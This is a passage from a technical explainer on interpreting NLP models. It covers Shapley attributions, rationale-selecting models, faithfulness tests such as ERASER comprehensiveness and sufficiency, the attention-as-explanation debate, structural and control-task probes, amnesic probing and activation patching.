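Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the players. To apply them here, we add the words one at a time, record how much each changes the probability, and average each word's changes over all possible orders. Each word keeps its place in the review regardless of when we add it.

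| Word added first | Change from "not" | Change from "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| "not" | 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 | 0.7 − 0.4 = +0.3 |
| "bad" | 0.7 − 0.1 = +0.6 | 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4 |
| Average | +0.25 | −0.05 |

These scores add up to 0.2, as we wanted. For M words, the general formula is

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

where S runs over all sets of words that leave out word i, and |S| is the number of words in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the words in S come before i.

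Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, popularized this approach under the name SHAP. They proved that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of scores, only Shapley values have all three of the following properties. The scores plus a starting value add up to the output. A missing feature gets a score of zero. If a model changes so that a feature's contribution grows or stays the same regardless of the other features, its score doesn't fall. LIME with its usual settings lacks at least one of these properties, but different weights make its linear model produce Shapley values.

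The main drawback is the amount of computation, because M words have 2^M subsets. A review of 30 words has over a billion, so programs estimate the values from a sample of them. Another difficulty is deciding what the network's output would be with a word missing. Lundberg and Lee define it as the average output over the values that the missing features could take, given the features that are present. To calculate this average, they often assume that features are independent, but words depend on each other. Filling the gap after "not" with random words from other reviews would mostly produce nonsense.

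### When words interact

On its own, "not" would lower the probability by 0.1 and "bad" would lower it by 0.4. Together, these effects would bring it from 0.5 to 0, but the actual probability is 0.7, so the combination must add 0.7. Shapley values assign half of this to each word, so "not" gets −0.1 + 0.35 = 0.25 and "bad" gets −0.4 + 0.35 = −0.05. The removal scores assign the full 0.7 to each word, so their sum is far too high.

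A reader can't tell from either pair of scores that the network combined the two words. A second network could give "not" alone 0.75 and "bad" alone 0.45, with the same 0.5 for an empty text and 0.7 for "not bad". In this network each word always changes the score by the same amount, and negation plays no part. Yet its Shapley values are also +0.25 and −0.05. A reader can't tell from the scores alone which of the two networks produced them, and would be wrong to conclude from the first pair that "not" is a favourable word.

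Methods that divide the change exactly can also give different scores. Sundararajan and colleagues use the example of min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two inputs, with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a baseline of zero for both. Integrated gradients assign all the credit to x₁, which determines the result, while Shapley values assign half to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a preference for either answer somewhat subjective, and they admit that integrated gradients don't address interactions between inputs or the logic of the network. Separate tests are needed to check whether a set of scores is accurate about a given model.

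### Models that select their evidence first

Instead of scoring words afterwards, a developer can build a model that has to commit itself to a few of them. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, did this with two networks. The first, the generator, selects words from the text as a rationale. The second, the encoder, receives only those words and makes the prediction. Nobody marks the right words in the training data. Training lowers the sum of three quantities:

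prediction error + λ₁ × (number of words selected) + λ₂ × (number of switches between selected and unselected words)

The second term keeps the rationale short, and the third favours phrases over scattered words. λ₁ and λ₂ weight these two terms. Since a word is either selected or not, the generator's choice has no ordinary gradient, so training has to try random selections and compare the results.

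Lei and colleagues trained the system on beer reviews, whose writers had rated appearance, smell and palate separately. For a five-star rating of one beer's appearance, the rationale was "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". They compared the rationales with about 1,000 reviews in which people had marked the topic of each sentence. For appearance, 96.3 per cent of the selected words came from sentences on that topic, compared with 80.6 per cent for a model that used attention. The system's figure was 95.1 per cent for smell and 80.2 per cent for palate. It selected 14 per cent of the words for appearance and 7 per cent for each of the other two. According to *Learning with Latent Structures in Natural Language Processing* (2022), a survey, the system performed about as well as with the full text while using at most 30 per cent of it in most cases.

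Unlike scores, this design guarantees that words outside the rationale can't reach the encoder. But the generator, which is itself an opaque network, reads the whole text. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes how this could defeat the purpose. Suppose the generator works out the label itself, then selects the first word of the review if the label is positive and the first two if it is negative. The encoder then only has to count the words. The system would be as accurate as any opaque model, but the rationale wouldn't explain how it chose the label.

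Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, looked for signs of such codes in trained systems. They gave a separate network the pattern of selected and unselected positions, without the words, and had it guess the system's decision. For the design by Lei and colleagues, it guessed correctly for 69 per cent of one set of film reviews, where chance would give 50. On a set of medical texts, it did no better than chance. They note that the positive results don't prove that the system's second network uses the pattern. The pattern could match the decision without being a code, for instance if unfavourable reviews contain longer passages of criticism.

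Even without a code, a generator can obscure how a decision was made. Given "The plot was dull but the acting was superb", it might pass on only "superb", from which any reader would predict a favourable label. The generator has then already done the difficult part of the decision, which was weighing "superb" against "dull".

Zheng and colleagues tested how well people could understand the selection. They replaced single words with near-synonyms, such as "story" with "narrative", and kept the cases where the prediction stayed the same. The rationale still changed in 33.5 per cent of these cases for one model and 22.6 per cent for another. They also showed ten of a model's decisions to graduate students who knew machine learning, and asked them to match rationales to sentences before and after a replacement. The students got 45 of 80 pairs right, about what guessing would give. The study was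 small, but the students were better prepared than most users would be.

Jacovi and Goldberg propose reversing the order, so that the model predicts from the full text before a selector picks evidence for that decision. The model must then reach the same decision from the evidence alone. They make the more modest claim that the selected words support the decision. Zheng and colleagues object that this check still runs the model on texts with words missing, where its output may be arbitrary.

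Another solution is to use a simple selection rule. In *Why do you think that?*, Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych (2020) have one network make a separate prediction from each sentence of a document, then use the prediction with the highest confidence. On a fact-checking task this was right 90.1 per cent of the time, against 90.2 per cent for an ordinary network given the whole document. On film reviews it was right only 60.6 per cent of the time, against 90.1 per cent, mainly because a review contains evidence for both labels and no single sentence is enough to decide between them. Even when the method works, it doesn't show which part of the chosen sentence mattered.

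### Explaining a long answer

In the examples so far, the output to explain was a single probability, that of a label. A chatbot's answer may have 500 tokens, each with its own probability, so anyone who wants an explanation has to choose which tokens it should cover. Sundararajan and colleagues explained a translation system one token at a time. When it translated "good morning ladies and gentlemen" into German, most of the credit for "und" went to "and". This works well for translation, where an output word often has a counterpart in the input.

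In other tasks, the input may be further back. Li, Chen and colleagues calculated gradients for a network that had learned to repeat its input, and found that as the sentence went on, the input had less influence and the words already produced had more. If we explain only the last sentence of an answer and treat the earlier ones as given, the prompt may seem to have little influence, even though it shaped those earlier sentences.

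Longer outputs also require more computation. Sundararajan and colleagues needed 100 to 1,000 gradient calculations for each translated token, so a 500-token output would require 50,000 to 500,000. With a 2,000-token prompt, there would be a million scores, one for each pair of prompt and output tokens, which is too many for anyone to read.

Recent methods for long prompts therefore tend to use larger units, such as a statement in the answer and a passage in the prompt or in a retrieved document. They keep the wording of the statement fixed and measure how probable it is with and without a passage. Each measurement takes one run of a transformer, because the model doesn't have to generate the statement again. With 20 passages, removing each in turn takes 20 extra runs, while exact Shapley values would take over a million. Fitting a linear model to random deletions, as LIME does, falls in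 between. A developer can also start with large blocks of text and divide only those that affect the statement's probability.

Passages interact as words do. Suppose two retrieved documents both give the year in which a bridge opened, and the model states that year with a probability of 0.60 if it has at least one of them, but 0.01 if it has neither. Removing either one alone changes nothing, so both get a removal score of zero, although the statement depends on them. The removal scores miss the joint effect here, whereas they counted it twice in "not bad". The documents' Shapley values are 0.295 each.

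A score near zero may also mean that the model learned the fact in training, and tracing it to particular training documents is a separate problem. The retrieved passage may still confirm the statement, so a user can rely on the citation to check the year, but a developer can't use it to explain why the model gave that year, because a passage can support a statement without having caused the model to produce it.

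## How can anyone tell whether an explanation is true of the model?

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two standards for explanations. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. It can meet either standard without the other. For instance, a developer might train a second program to write reasons for a model's decisions, using reasons written by people as examples. Its texts would sound like human reasons, but nothing in this training would ensure that they describe what the model did.

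Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. Suppose the explanation lists earlier convictions, but the score depended mostly on the defendant's postcode. Because the explanation is convincing, the judge relies on a score that he or she might otherwise have rejected, whereas an implausible explanation would at least have put the judge on guard.

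Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not rely on human ratings or any other human judgement. People can't tell whether an explanation matches the model's reasoning, because if they understood that reasoning they wouldn't need the explanation. Their ratings measure only how plausible the explanation seems. Comparing an explanation with the words that people consider important has the same defect, because a model may use bad reasons whether or not its answer is right, and a faithful explanation has to report them. For example, nobody would have marked "Posting" as evidence of atheism, but LIME was useful because it reported that word.

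Jacovi and Goldberg also reject testing explanations by whether they help users make better decisions. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would tend to trust the sensible-looking explanations and so do better at their task, even though the highlights would be unrelated to how the model decided.

### Three assumptions behind the tests

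Without human judges, researchers have to test for properties they think a faithful explanation must have. Jacovi and Goldberg trace these tests to three assumptions, which they describe without endorsing.

The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, so a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for models that make the same predictions. But this assumption is easy to doubt. Someone could run the film-review program on every possible review of up to ten words, store the results in a table, and write a second program that looks them up. Both programs would give the same answers to these reviews, but only the first would add up weights, so a faithful method ought to explain them differently.

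The prediction assumption applies the same idea to a single model: it makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. An explanation should therefore stay much the same when a small change to the input doesn't affect the output. One test is to replace "story" with "narrative" in a review. Jacovi and Goldberg note that such tests are hard to apply to language because text is discrete. A researcher can't change a word by a tiny amount, as they can the brightness of an image. A near-synonym may be much rarer than the original word, and the model may have reached the same label in a different way.

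The linearity assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. Heat maps that colour each word by its importance score depend on this assumption, and so do tests that delete the highest-scoring words. The assumption fails for the review "not bad", since each word's effect depends on the other.

All three assumptions are better suited to refuting explanations than to confirming them, because a single counterexample can show that a method is not always faithful, while proving that it always is would require checking a vast number of inputs.

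### Measuring the effect of deletion

Most automatic tests of faithfulness delete words and record how the output changes. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned this into two standard measures and published them with seven collections of texts in which people had marked the evidence for each label. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives to its chosen label for the full text x, and let r be the rationale, the words that the explanation picks out. Then

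comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Suppose a model gives its label a probability of 0.90 on the full text, 0.35 with the rationale removed, and 0.85 on the rationale alone. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55 and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. High comprehensiveness is good because the prediction depended on those words. For sufficiency, despite the name, a low number is good because the words alone were nearly enough for the prediction.

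We can check these measures on the film program because we know exactly how it works. For "The plot was dull but the acting was superb", the program uses the words "dull" and "superb" and reaches a probability of 0.73. A rationale with both words has a comprehensiveness of 0.73 − 0.50 = 0.23 and a sufficiency of 0. A rationale with only "superb" has a comprehensiveness of 0.73 − 0.12 = 0.61 and a sufficiency of 0.73 − 0.95 = −0.22. Both measures score the shorter rationale as better, although it gives only the evidence for the decision and omits "dull", which the program also used.

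Repeated words cause a different problem. If a review contains "superb" twice, the program's probability is 0.998, and deleting one occurrence lowers it only to 0.95. A rationale with just one "superb" therefore has a comprehensiveness of about 0.05, although it includes the only word with any influence.

Attribution methods produce scores for all words, not a rationale, so DeYoung and colleagues delete the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of words and average the results. They compared three kinds of score for the same networks, along with a random ordering of the words. The comprehensiveness figures for five of the collections were:

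| Task | Attention | Gradients | LIME | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging film reviews | 0.129 | 0.142 | 0.187 | 0.058 |
| Checking claims against sources | 0.037 | 0.059 | 0.212 | 0.034 |
| Answering questions about a passage | 0.036 | 0.077 | 0.213 | 0.029 |
| Answering common-sense questions | 0.080 | 0.124 | 0.223 | 0.072 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 0.105 | 0.180 | 0.437 | 0.081 |

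In the claim-checking task, deleting the words with the most attention had hardly more effect than deleting random words. The two remaining collections have much longer texts, so DeYoung and colleagues had to use a simpler network. On these, no method scored above 0.05.

The film reviews also show how much plausibility and faithfulness can differ. Attention agreed best with the words people had marked, followed by gradients and then LIME, the reverse of their order in the table. This reversal is not a general rule, since LIME did best on both measures in the last task. LIME has an advantage in any deletion test, because it calculates its scores from the effects of deleting words.

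DeYoung and colleagues did not apply these measures to models that select a rationale first and predict from it alone. They regard such models as faithful by construction. Jacovi and Goldberg warn against accepting such claims without testing them. They have good reason to be cautious, because the selecting network could encode its own decision in the rationale it selects.

### Texts unlike any in training

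Deletion tests share a weakness with removal scores. If the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.35, the model may have lost its evidence or may only be reacting to unfamiliar gaps in the text, and the test can't distinguish the two. Comparing the result with deletions in a random order helps a little, since those also leave gaps, but gaps in some places may be more unfamiliar than gaps in others.

One remedy is to train a new model on texts that already have the words missing. DeYoung and colleagues mention a method that trains a new model for each fraction of deleted input, but they use the original model throughout. A retrained model has seen such gaps before, but it is not the model being explained. Suppose the original relied entirely on "superb". A model trained without that word could learn to use "wonderful" instead and be just as accurate, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that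 "superb" did not matter to the original.

Another remedy is to include texts with missing parts in the model's training data, so that a deletion test no longer gives it unfamiliar input. In *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) call the resulting models faithfulness-measurable. The method requires no change to the model's architecture, and researchers have used it with the transformers RoBERTa and GPT-2. Because developers can measure faithfulness directly in these models, they can also have a program search for the explanation with the best score.

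This answers the objection about strange texts better than retraining does, because the model under test is the one people will use. But it doesn't help anyone assessing a model already in use that wasn't trained this way. Madsen and colleagues add that developers must check that the training hasn't reduced accuracy, and that the search is difficult because there are so many combinations of words. An automatic search would also exploit any fault in the measure. For the film program, a search for the highest comprehensiveness would select "superb" and leave out "dull".

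A related approach is to train a model and its explanations together so that the explanations become faithful. But when a second network produces the explanations, it often learns to encode the prediction in them, as a rationale generator can.

### The dispute over attention weights

Attention weights are the best-known case in which researchers tested a popular kind of explanation and disagreed about the result. A network already computes these weights when it produces an output, and many papers presented them as showing which words were responsible for that output. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if this were so, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

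Jain and Wallace tested mainly recurrent networks that read each text in both directions. An encoder turns each word into a list of numbers that depends on both the word and those around it. The network averages these lists, using the attention weights, and predicts a label from the result. To compare attention with gradients, they used a correlation equal to the share of word pairs that the two methods rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. For film reviews it was 0.37, so the methods agreed on just over two-thirds of pairs, where chance would give half. For messages about baseball and hockey it was only 0.08 for one class and 0.13 for the other. Gradients and the effects of deleting single words generally agreed with each other much better than either agreed with attention.

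Jain and Wallace then changed the weights while keeping the rest of the network fixed. Shuffling the weights at random often made little difference, even when one word had a large weight. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed a classifier's output by no more than 0.01. In one unfavourable film review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the alternative weights emphasised "was", but the predicted probability that the review was favourable was 0.01 in both cases.

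Attention weights that pick out entirely different positions can produce the same prediction. Suppose that, after the encoder, three positions in a text would contribute −9.2, 0 and −4.6 to the sum z if each had all the attention. Weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 give z = −4.6, and so do weights of 0, 0 and 1. The logistic function turns this into 0.01 in both cases. With hundreds of positions and only one number to match, such alternatives are easy to find.

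Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested whether attention at least ranks the encoder's outputs correctly by importance. They set some attention weights to zero and rescaled the others to add up to 1, so that the rest of the network would still receive numbers in a familiar range. Removing the single output with the most attention usually had more effect than removing a random one. But in networks that weighted whole sentences, neither removal changed the decision for 84 to 90 per cent of texts.

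Serrano and Smith then removed items from the top of a ranking until the decision changed. They compared ranking by attention with ranking by gradients, which estimate how the decision responds to each attention weight. In every network with an encoder, gradients needed fewer removals than attention for at least 1.6 times as many texts as the reverse. In networks without an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better. Serrano and Smith think that a recurrent encoder spreads the information from a few important words over many positions. The network may then give a position a high weight because of information from other words, so a heat map that colours the word at that position would be misleading. Jain and Wallace's results fit this explanation. When they replaced the recurrent encoder with one that treated each word separately, the correlation for film reviews rose from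 0.37 to about 0.65.

### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlations convincing but objected to the experiments with altered weights. A network learns its attention together with its other parameters, so inserting weights from outside separates parts that were trained to work together. Jain and Wallace had also searched for alternative weights one text at a time, without showing that any trained network would produce them. Even if an alternative exists, the original weights may still be *an* explanation, though not the only one.

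Wiegreffe and Pinter first tested whether the networks needed attention by fixing all the attention weights at the same value. For news articles, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. For hospital records of diabetes, it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. If a network does just as well with equal weights, it should also do well with shuffled ones, so such a task can't settle the dispute. They also trained eight networks that differed only in their random starting values. For records without a diabetes diagnosis, attention varied so much among these networks that it made the alternative weights found by Jain and Wallace seem less surprising.

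They then trained a whole network as an adversary. Its training minimised

(difference in predictions) − λ × (difference in attention)

where the differences are from the original network and λ sets how much the second one counts. With λ = 0.001, the adversary for film reviews had attention that differed from the original by 0.615 on a scale that ends at 0.69. Its predictions differed by only 0.022 on average, and its F1 score was 0.905, compared with 0.902 for the original. For this task, then, a single trained network can make nearly the same predictions with very different attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter still considered the original experiment a considerable exaggeration, because altering each text separately had made even larger differences possible at less cost.

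Their last test used a simpler network that looks at each word without its neighbours, and they gave it attention weights from various sources. The F1 scores were:

| Source of the weights | Film reviews | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Same weight for every word | 0.863 | 0.404 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.888 | 0.699 |
| Original network | 0.905 | 0.753 |
| Adversary | 0.700 | 0.503 |

The original weights helped the simple network more than weights it had learned itself, so they must contain information about which words matter for the task. This is good evidence that attention is not arbitrary, but weaker evidence that it is faithful. The adversary may have moved information to unusual positions and attended to it there. Its weights would then be useless to a network that processes each word in isolation, but could still accurately explain the adversary's own decisions. Also, weights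 that pick out generally useful words can help a second network even if the first network decided some cases in another way.

Later work questioned the adversary. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) argues that an adversary that has to copy the original's predictions, including its mistakes, will tend to use similar patterns in the data, which severely limits the search for different attention. On this view, Wiegreffe and Pinter may have underestimated how much attention can vary. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the same method failed to produce different attention for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Attention may be harder to replace in these tasks, or the method may not suit them.

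In the recurrent classifiers under dispute, an attention heat map does not reliably rank the words by importance, and Wiegreffe and Pinter do not claim that it does. They write that the adversarial models they trained should give pause to anyone looking for "one true, faithful interpretation". However, Jain and Wallace's title, "Attention is not Explanation", is too sweeping, because attention does carry information about the words. It is a better guide to their importance where the encoder mixes them less and the task depends on attention. The two sides also wanted different things from an explanation. For Wiegreffe and Pinter, attention can still be a plausible explanation, and they say that only human evaluation could test this.

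### Attention in transformers

These experiments do not show how attention behaves in a transformer, which has many sets of attention weights, called heads, in each layer. *Enjoy the Salience* (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2021) reports what fraction of the words the researchers had to delete, starting with the highest scores, before a transformer changed its classification. On a collection of short film reviews, the fraction was 55 per cent when they ranked words by attention, 63 per cent by integrated gradients, and 66 per cent in random order. Attention did at least as well as every other method on four of five tasks, unlike in most of Serrano and Smith's networks. Yet an explanation that covers more than half of a sentence is of little use. The paper cites an earlier study in which attention also generally did better than gradients, but also others in which researchers altered a transformer's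 attention with little effect on its performance.

They also trained transformers to direct their attention to words that a separate keyword program rated as important. In 19 of 20 comparisons, they could then change the decision by deleting fewer words, with little or no loss of accuracy. They conclude that the explanations became more faithful. But a more fragile model would also change its decision sooner, whatever the order of deletion. Serrano and Smith saw this in their networks without an encoder, where even random deletions changed the decision sooner. Chrysostomou and Aletras's main results include random deletions only for the ordinary models, so they can't rule out that the training made the models more fragile.

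An attention head may also seem to have an identifiable function. In the news summariser studied by Baan and colleagues, one head focused on place names. On average, it gave about 30 per cent of its attention to names of people, places and organisations, which made up only 10 per cent of the words. This could suggest that the summariser uses the head to decide which places to mention.

Baan and colleagues tested such claims by switching off one head at a time and comparing the new summaries with human-written ones using ROUGE-1, which counts the words two summaries share. Apart from one head that was trained to copy words from the article, no single head made a statistically significant difference. They then continued training the summariser with a penalty for each head in use. It stopped using 34 of the 64 heads they examined, including the one for place names, and its score fell only from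 38.76 to 38.67. Almost half of the remaining heads attended to neighbouring words, which is easy to describe but reveals little about how the model produces a summary.

One could object that ROUGE-1 is too coarse to detect the head's effect. A summary that names the wrong city differs from the right one by a single word, so the head could matter for place names without affecting the average score. Other heads may also take over when one is missing, especially if training continues. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that the head did nothing in the intact model, but it does show that a readable attention pattern is not enough to establish that the system depends on it. In an earlier paper, *Do Transformer Attention Heads Provide Transparency in Abstractive Summarization?*, Baan, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2019) suggested a more direct test for future work, which was to force the place-name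 head to attend to people and see whether people replaced places in the summary.

Making attention easier to read did not solve the problem. Baan and colleagues replaced softmax with a function that can set weights to exactly zero. In the encoder, 97 per cent of the weights became zero, the heads specialised more clearly, and nine of them now made a significant difference when switched off. But when they again penalised the use of heads, this model could do without even more of them, 43 of 64. One of the few heads left in the encoder attended almost exclusively to the word "the".

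A second summariser with the same design, trained from different random starting values, scored almost the same on average, but none of its heads handled place names. On individual articles, the two models' scores differed by eight points on average, so they may have worked differently. A description of one model's heads therefore can't serve as documentation for another, even one with the same architecture and training data.

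### Faithfulness by degree

Jacovi and Goldberg think researchers should ask how faithful a method is, rather than whether it is faithful. An explanation that people can read has to leave out some of what a large model does, so with enough effort someone will always find an input for which it is wrong. If one such input disqualifies a method, no method will pass. They propose that researchers could instead establish for which models and tasks a method is faithful enough to be useful, or estimate how far to trust it for a particular kind of input or a single input.

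The attention experiments support the idea that faithfulness varies in this way. Jain and Wallace found that changing the weights usually mattered when a record indicated diabetes, probably because a few words were decisive, and often didn't matter when it didn't. A single verdict on attention would hide this difference. Madsen and colleagues draw a less hopeful conclusion from similar evidence. They argue that importance scores lack the generality that made them attractive, because their faithfulness depends on both the model and the task, and they cite theoretical work suggesting that faithful post-hoc scores may be impossible. However, a developer with only one model and one task doesn't need a general method, and could test several on that model and use the most faithful.

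Grading explanations is the better approach, but the existing measures don't yet provide the grades. A comprehensiveness of 0.19 has no fixed meaning, because a model that depends on a few words will score higher than one that uses the whole text, even if the explanations are equally good. Published figures should at least include a random order for comparison, as those of DeYoung and colleagues do. Faults in a measure also affect its grades, and for the film program an incomplete rationale would get the best grade. Testing the measures on programs whose workings are known would expose some of these faults.

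Average faithfulness is of limited use to the judge. A developer looking for common errors would value a method that was faithful in 95 per cent of cases, but the judge would still not know whether the explanation of this defendant's score was among the other 5 per cent. The judge needs a grade of faithfulness for the single case, which is the most difficult kind to provide, and Jacovi and Goldberg offer no method for producing it. They present their whole proposal as a challenge to the field.

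Most of these tests also assume that the output is one of a few labels. Serrano and Smith point out that in translation or language modelling almost any deletion might change the output, so a changed decision is little evidence of which parts of the input were important. A researcher could instead apply the ERASER formulas to the probability of a fixed statement in a chatbot's answer. But if deleting a document made "The bridge opened in 1932" less probable and "It opened to traffic in 1932" more probable by the same amount, comprehensiveness would be high even though the model would still give the same year.

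## What can be learned from a model's internal states?

Attribution methods score the input, but a researcher who has the model's parameters can also study its internal states, the numbers it computes before producing an output. BERT-base, a transformer from Google, computes a list of 768 numbers for every token at each layer. People can't tell what these numbers mean by looking at them, so computational linguists have developed indirect ways to find out what information they contain and whether the model uses it.

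### Probes

Suppose a researcher wants to train a probe, or small classifier, to find out whether a model's states distinguish nouns from verbs. She freezes the model's parameters and runs it on sentences in which people have labeled every word's part of speech. For each word, she stores the state at one layer with the word's label. She then trains the probe on most of these pairs. The probe can be as simple as the film program, with one weight for each of the state's 768 numbers. She then measures how often it labels words in new sentences correctly. If it does far better than always guessing the most common label, the states must contain information about parts of speech, even though the text the model learned from had no such labels.

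Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for the syntax tree of a whole sentence. In "The actor in the films sings", links join "sings" to its subject "actor", "actor" to "in", and "in" to "films". The distance between two words is the number of links between them, so "films" is three links away from "sings" even though the words are neighbours. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) proves that the distances between all pairs of words determine which words are linked. A probe that recovers the distances therefore recovers the tree, except for the direction of each link.

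Hewitt and Manning's probe consists of a single table of weights, B, which turns each state h into a point in a new space. Training adjusts B until the squared distance between two points,

|B(h_i − h_j)|²

is as close as possible to the number of links between words i and j. A tree can fit squared distances exactly. If "sings" is at (0, 0, 0), "actor" at (1, 0, 0), "in" at (1, 1, 0) and "films" at (1, 1, 1), the squared distance from "sings" to "films" is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, and the other pairs come out right too.

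On newspaper text, the probe placed 82.5 per cent of the links correctly with states from BERT-large, a bigger version of BERT, and 77.0 per cent with states from ELMo, an older recurrent network. Joining each word to the next gets 48.9 per cent. The best baseline, which passed ELMo's word embeddings through a layer with random, untrained weights, reached 59.8 per cent. The probe also needed few dimensions to recover the tree. Each BERT-large state has 1,024 numbers, but the probe stopped improving once the new space had 64 or 128 dimensions. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) applies the same probe to newer models, along with an extension that also predicts the direction and type of each link.

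### Did the probe learn the task itself?

Baselines matter because a probe learns from labelled examples, so its accuracy may reflect its own training more than the model's. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a sufficiently powerful probe with enough data can learn any task from states that preserve all the information in the input. A probe for parts of speech, for example, could memorise that "dog" is a noun.

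Their remedy is to give the probe a second task that only memory can solve. They assign every word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 tags at random, so that "dog", for instance, always has tag 17. They then subtract the accuracy on this control task from the accuracy on the real one and call the difference selectivity. For the first layer of ELMo, the percentages were:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
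|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes predict parts of speech about equally well, but the largest predicts meaningless labels almost as well. Measuring selectivity can also reverse a conclusion about the model. A linear probe is slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but its selectivity is higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer just because that layer makes it easier to identify words.

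This suggestion points to a weakness in selectivity as a measure. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probing method that reached 74.48 per cent on random tags, only 19.80 points below its result for parts of speech. By this measure, it would be the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. The random tags depend only on the identity of the word, so any probe will do better on them when the states make that identity easy to read. Selectivity is therefore safer for comparing probes on the same states than for comparing layers or models. Control tasks remain in use, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, explains them in its discussion of probing.

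### Information that the model doesn't use

Even a perfectly selective probe shows only that the model's internal states contain the information. The film program counts how often "the" occurs in a review and multiplies the count by zero. A probe could read this count without error, but the count has no effect on the program's decision.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether a model uses a property by removing it from the model's internal states and checking whether the model got worse. They trained a linear probe for the property, which identifies directions in the space of states, and then set every state to zero along those directions. They repeated this with new probes, which found weaker traces of the property, until no linear probe did noticeably better than guessing the most common label. They then had BERT predict words from the altered states.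 Before any removal, BERT was right about 94 per cent of the time. Because removing any directions might make its predictions worse, they also removed an equal number of random directions for comparison.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Words right after removal (%) | Words right after random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic link type | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
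| Detailed part of speech | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

The probe was 85 per cent accurate at identifying whether a word starts a phrase, but BERT predicted words just as well without this information. Removing information about the broad part of speech, however, hurt BERT's predictions far more than removing random directions did. Across the six properties studied, probe accuracy did not correlate with how much removing the property hurt word prediction, though six is a small sample for measuring a correlation.

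The first row is weak evidence. The method removed 738 of the state's 768 directions, and removing directions at random did almost as much damage. When Elazar and colleagues gave the true labels back to the model and retrained its last step, its accuracy returned to 97 per cent for the broad part of speech but only to 74 per cent for link types, so the method must have removed other information too.

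The result for phrases is also limited, because BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid the word, as in most of BERT's training, removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy from 57.7 to 56.9 per cent, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.5. They also altered only the final states, and they suggest that earlier layers may already have used the phrase boundaries.

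### Patching one sentence into another

Activation patching is a more precise causal intervention, because it replaces one state with another instead of deleting a property everywhere. It needs a clean sentence and an altered one. For example, the clean sentence might begin "The actor in the films", after which a model should prefer "sings" to "sing", and the altered one "The actors in the films", after which it should prefer "sing". The researcher runs the model on both and stores all the states. She then runs the altered sentence again with one state replaced by the corresponding state from the clean run, and the model calculates the rest.

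Suppose the model's score for "sings" minus its score for "sing" is +3 for the clean sentence and −3 for the altered one. Replacing the state at "actors" in an early layer raises the difference to +2.4, 90 per cent of the way back. Replacing the state at "films" in the same layer changes nothing. In a late layer the results are the other way round. We can conclude that the model first stores the subject's number at the subject itself and later moves it to the last word, where it predicts the verb. But what we can conclude depends on the pair of sentences. These two differ only in number, so the experiment can't show how the model identified the subject.

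*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) combines patching with probes. The researchers trained probes to predict which states from a model's chain of thought, its written intermediate reasoning, would recover the answer when patched in. States from earlier in the chain recovered the answer more often, so a probe might do well just by recognising a state's position. To rule this out, the researchers adapted the control task by shuffling the labels among states at the same position. At the layers they focused on, all 50 probes did better than these controls.

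### One circuit in full

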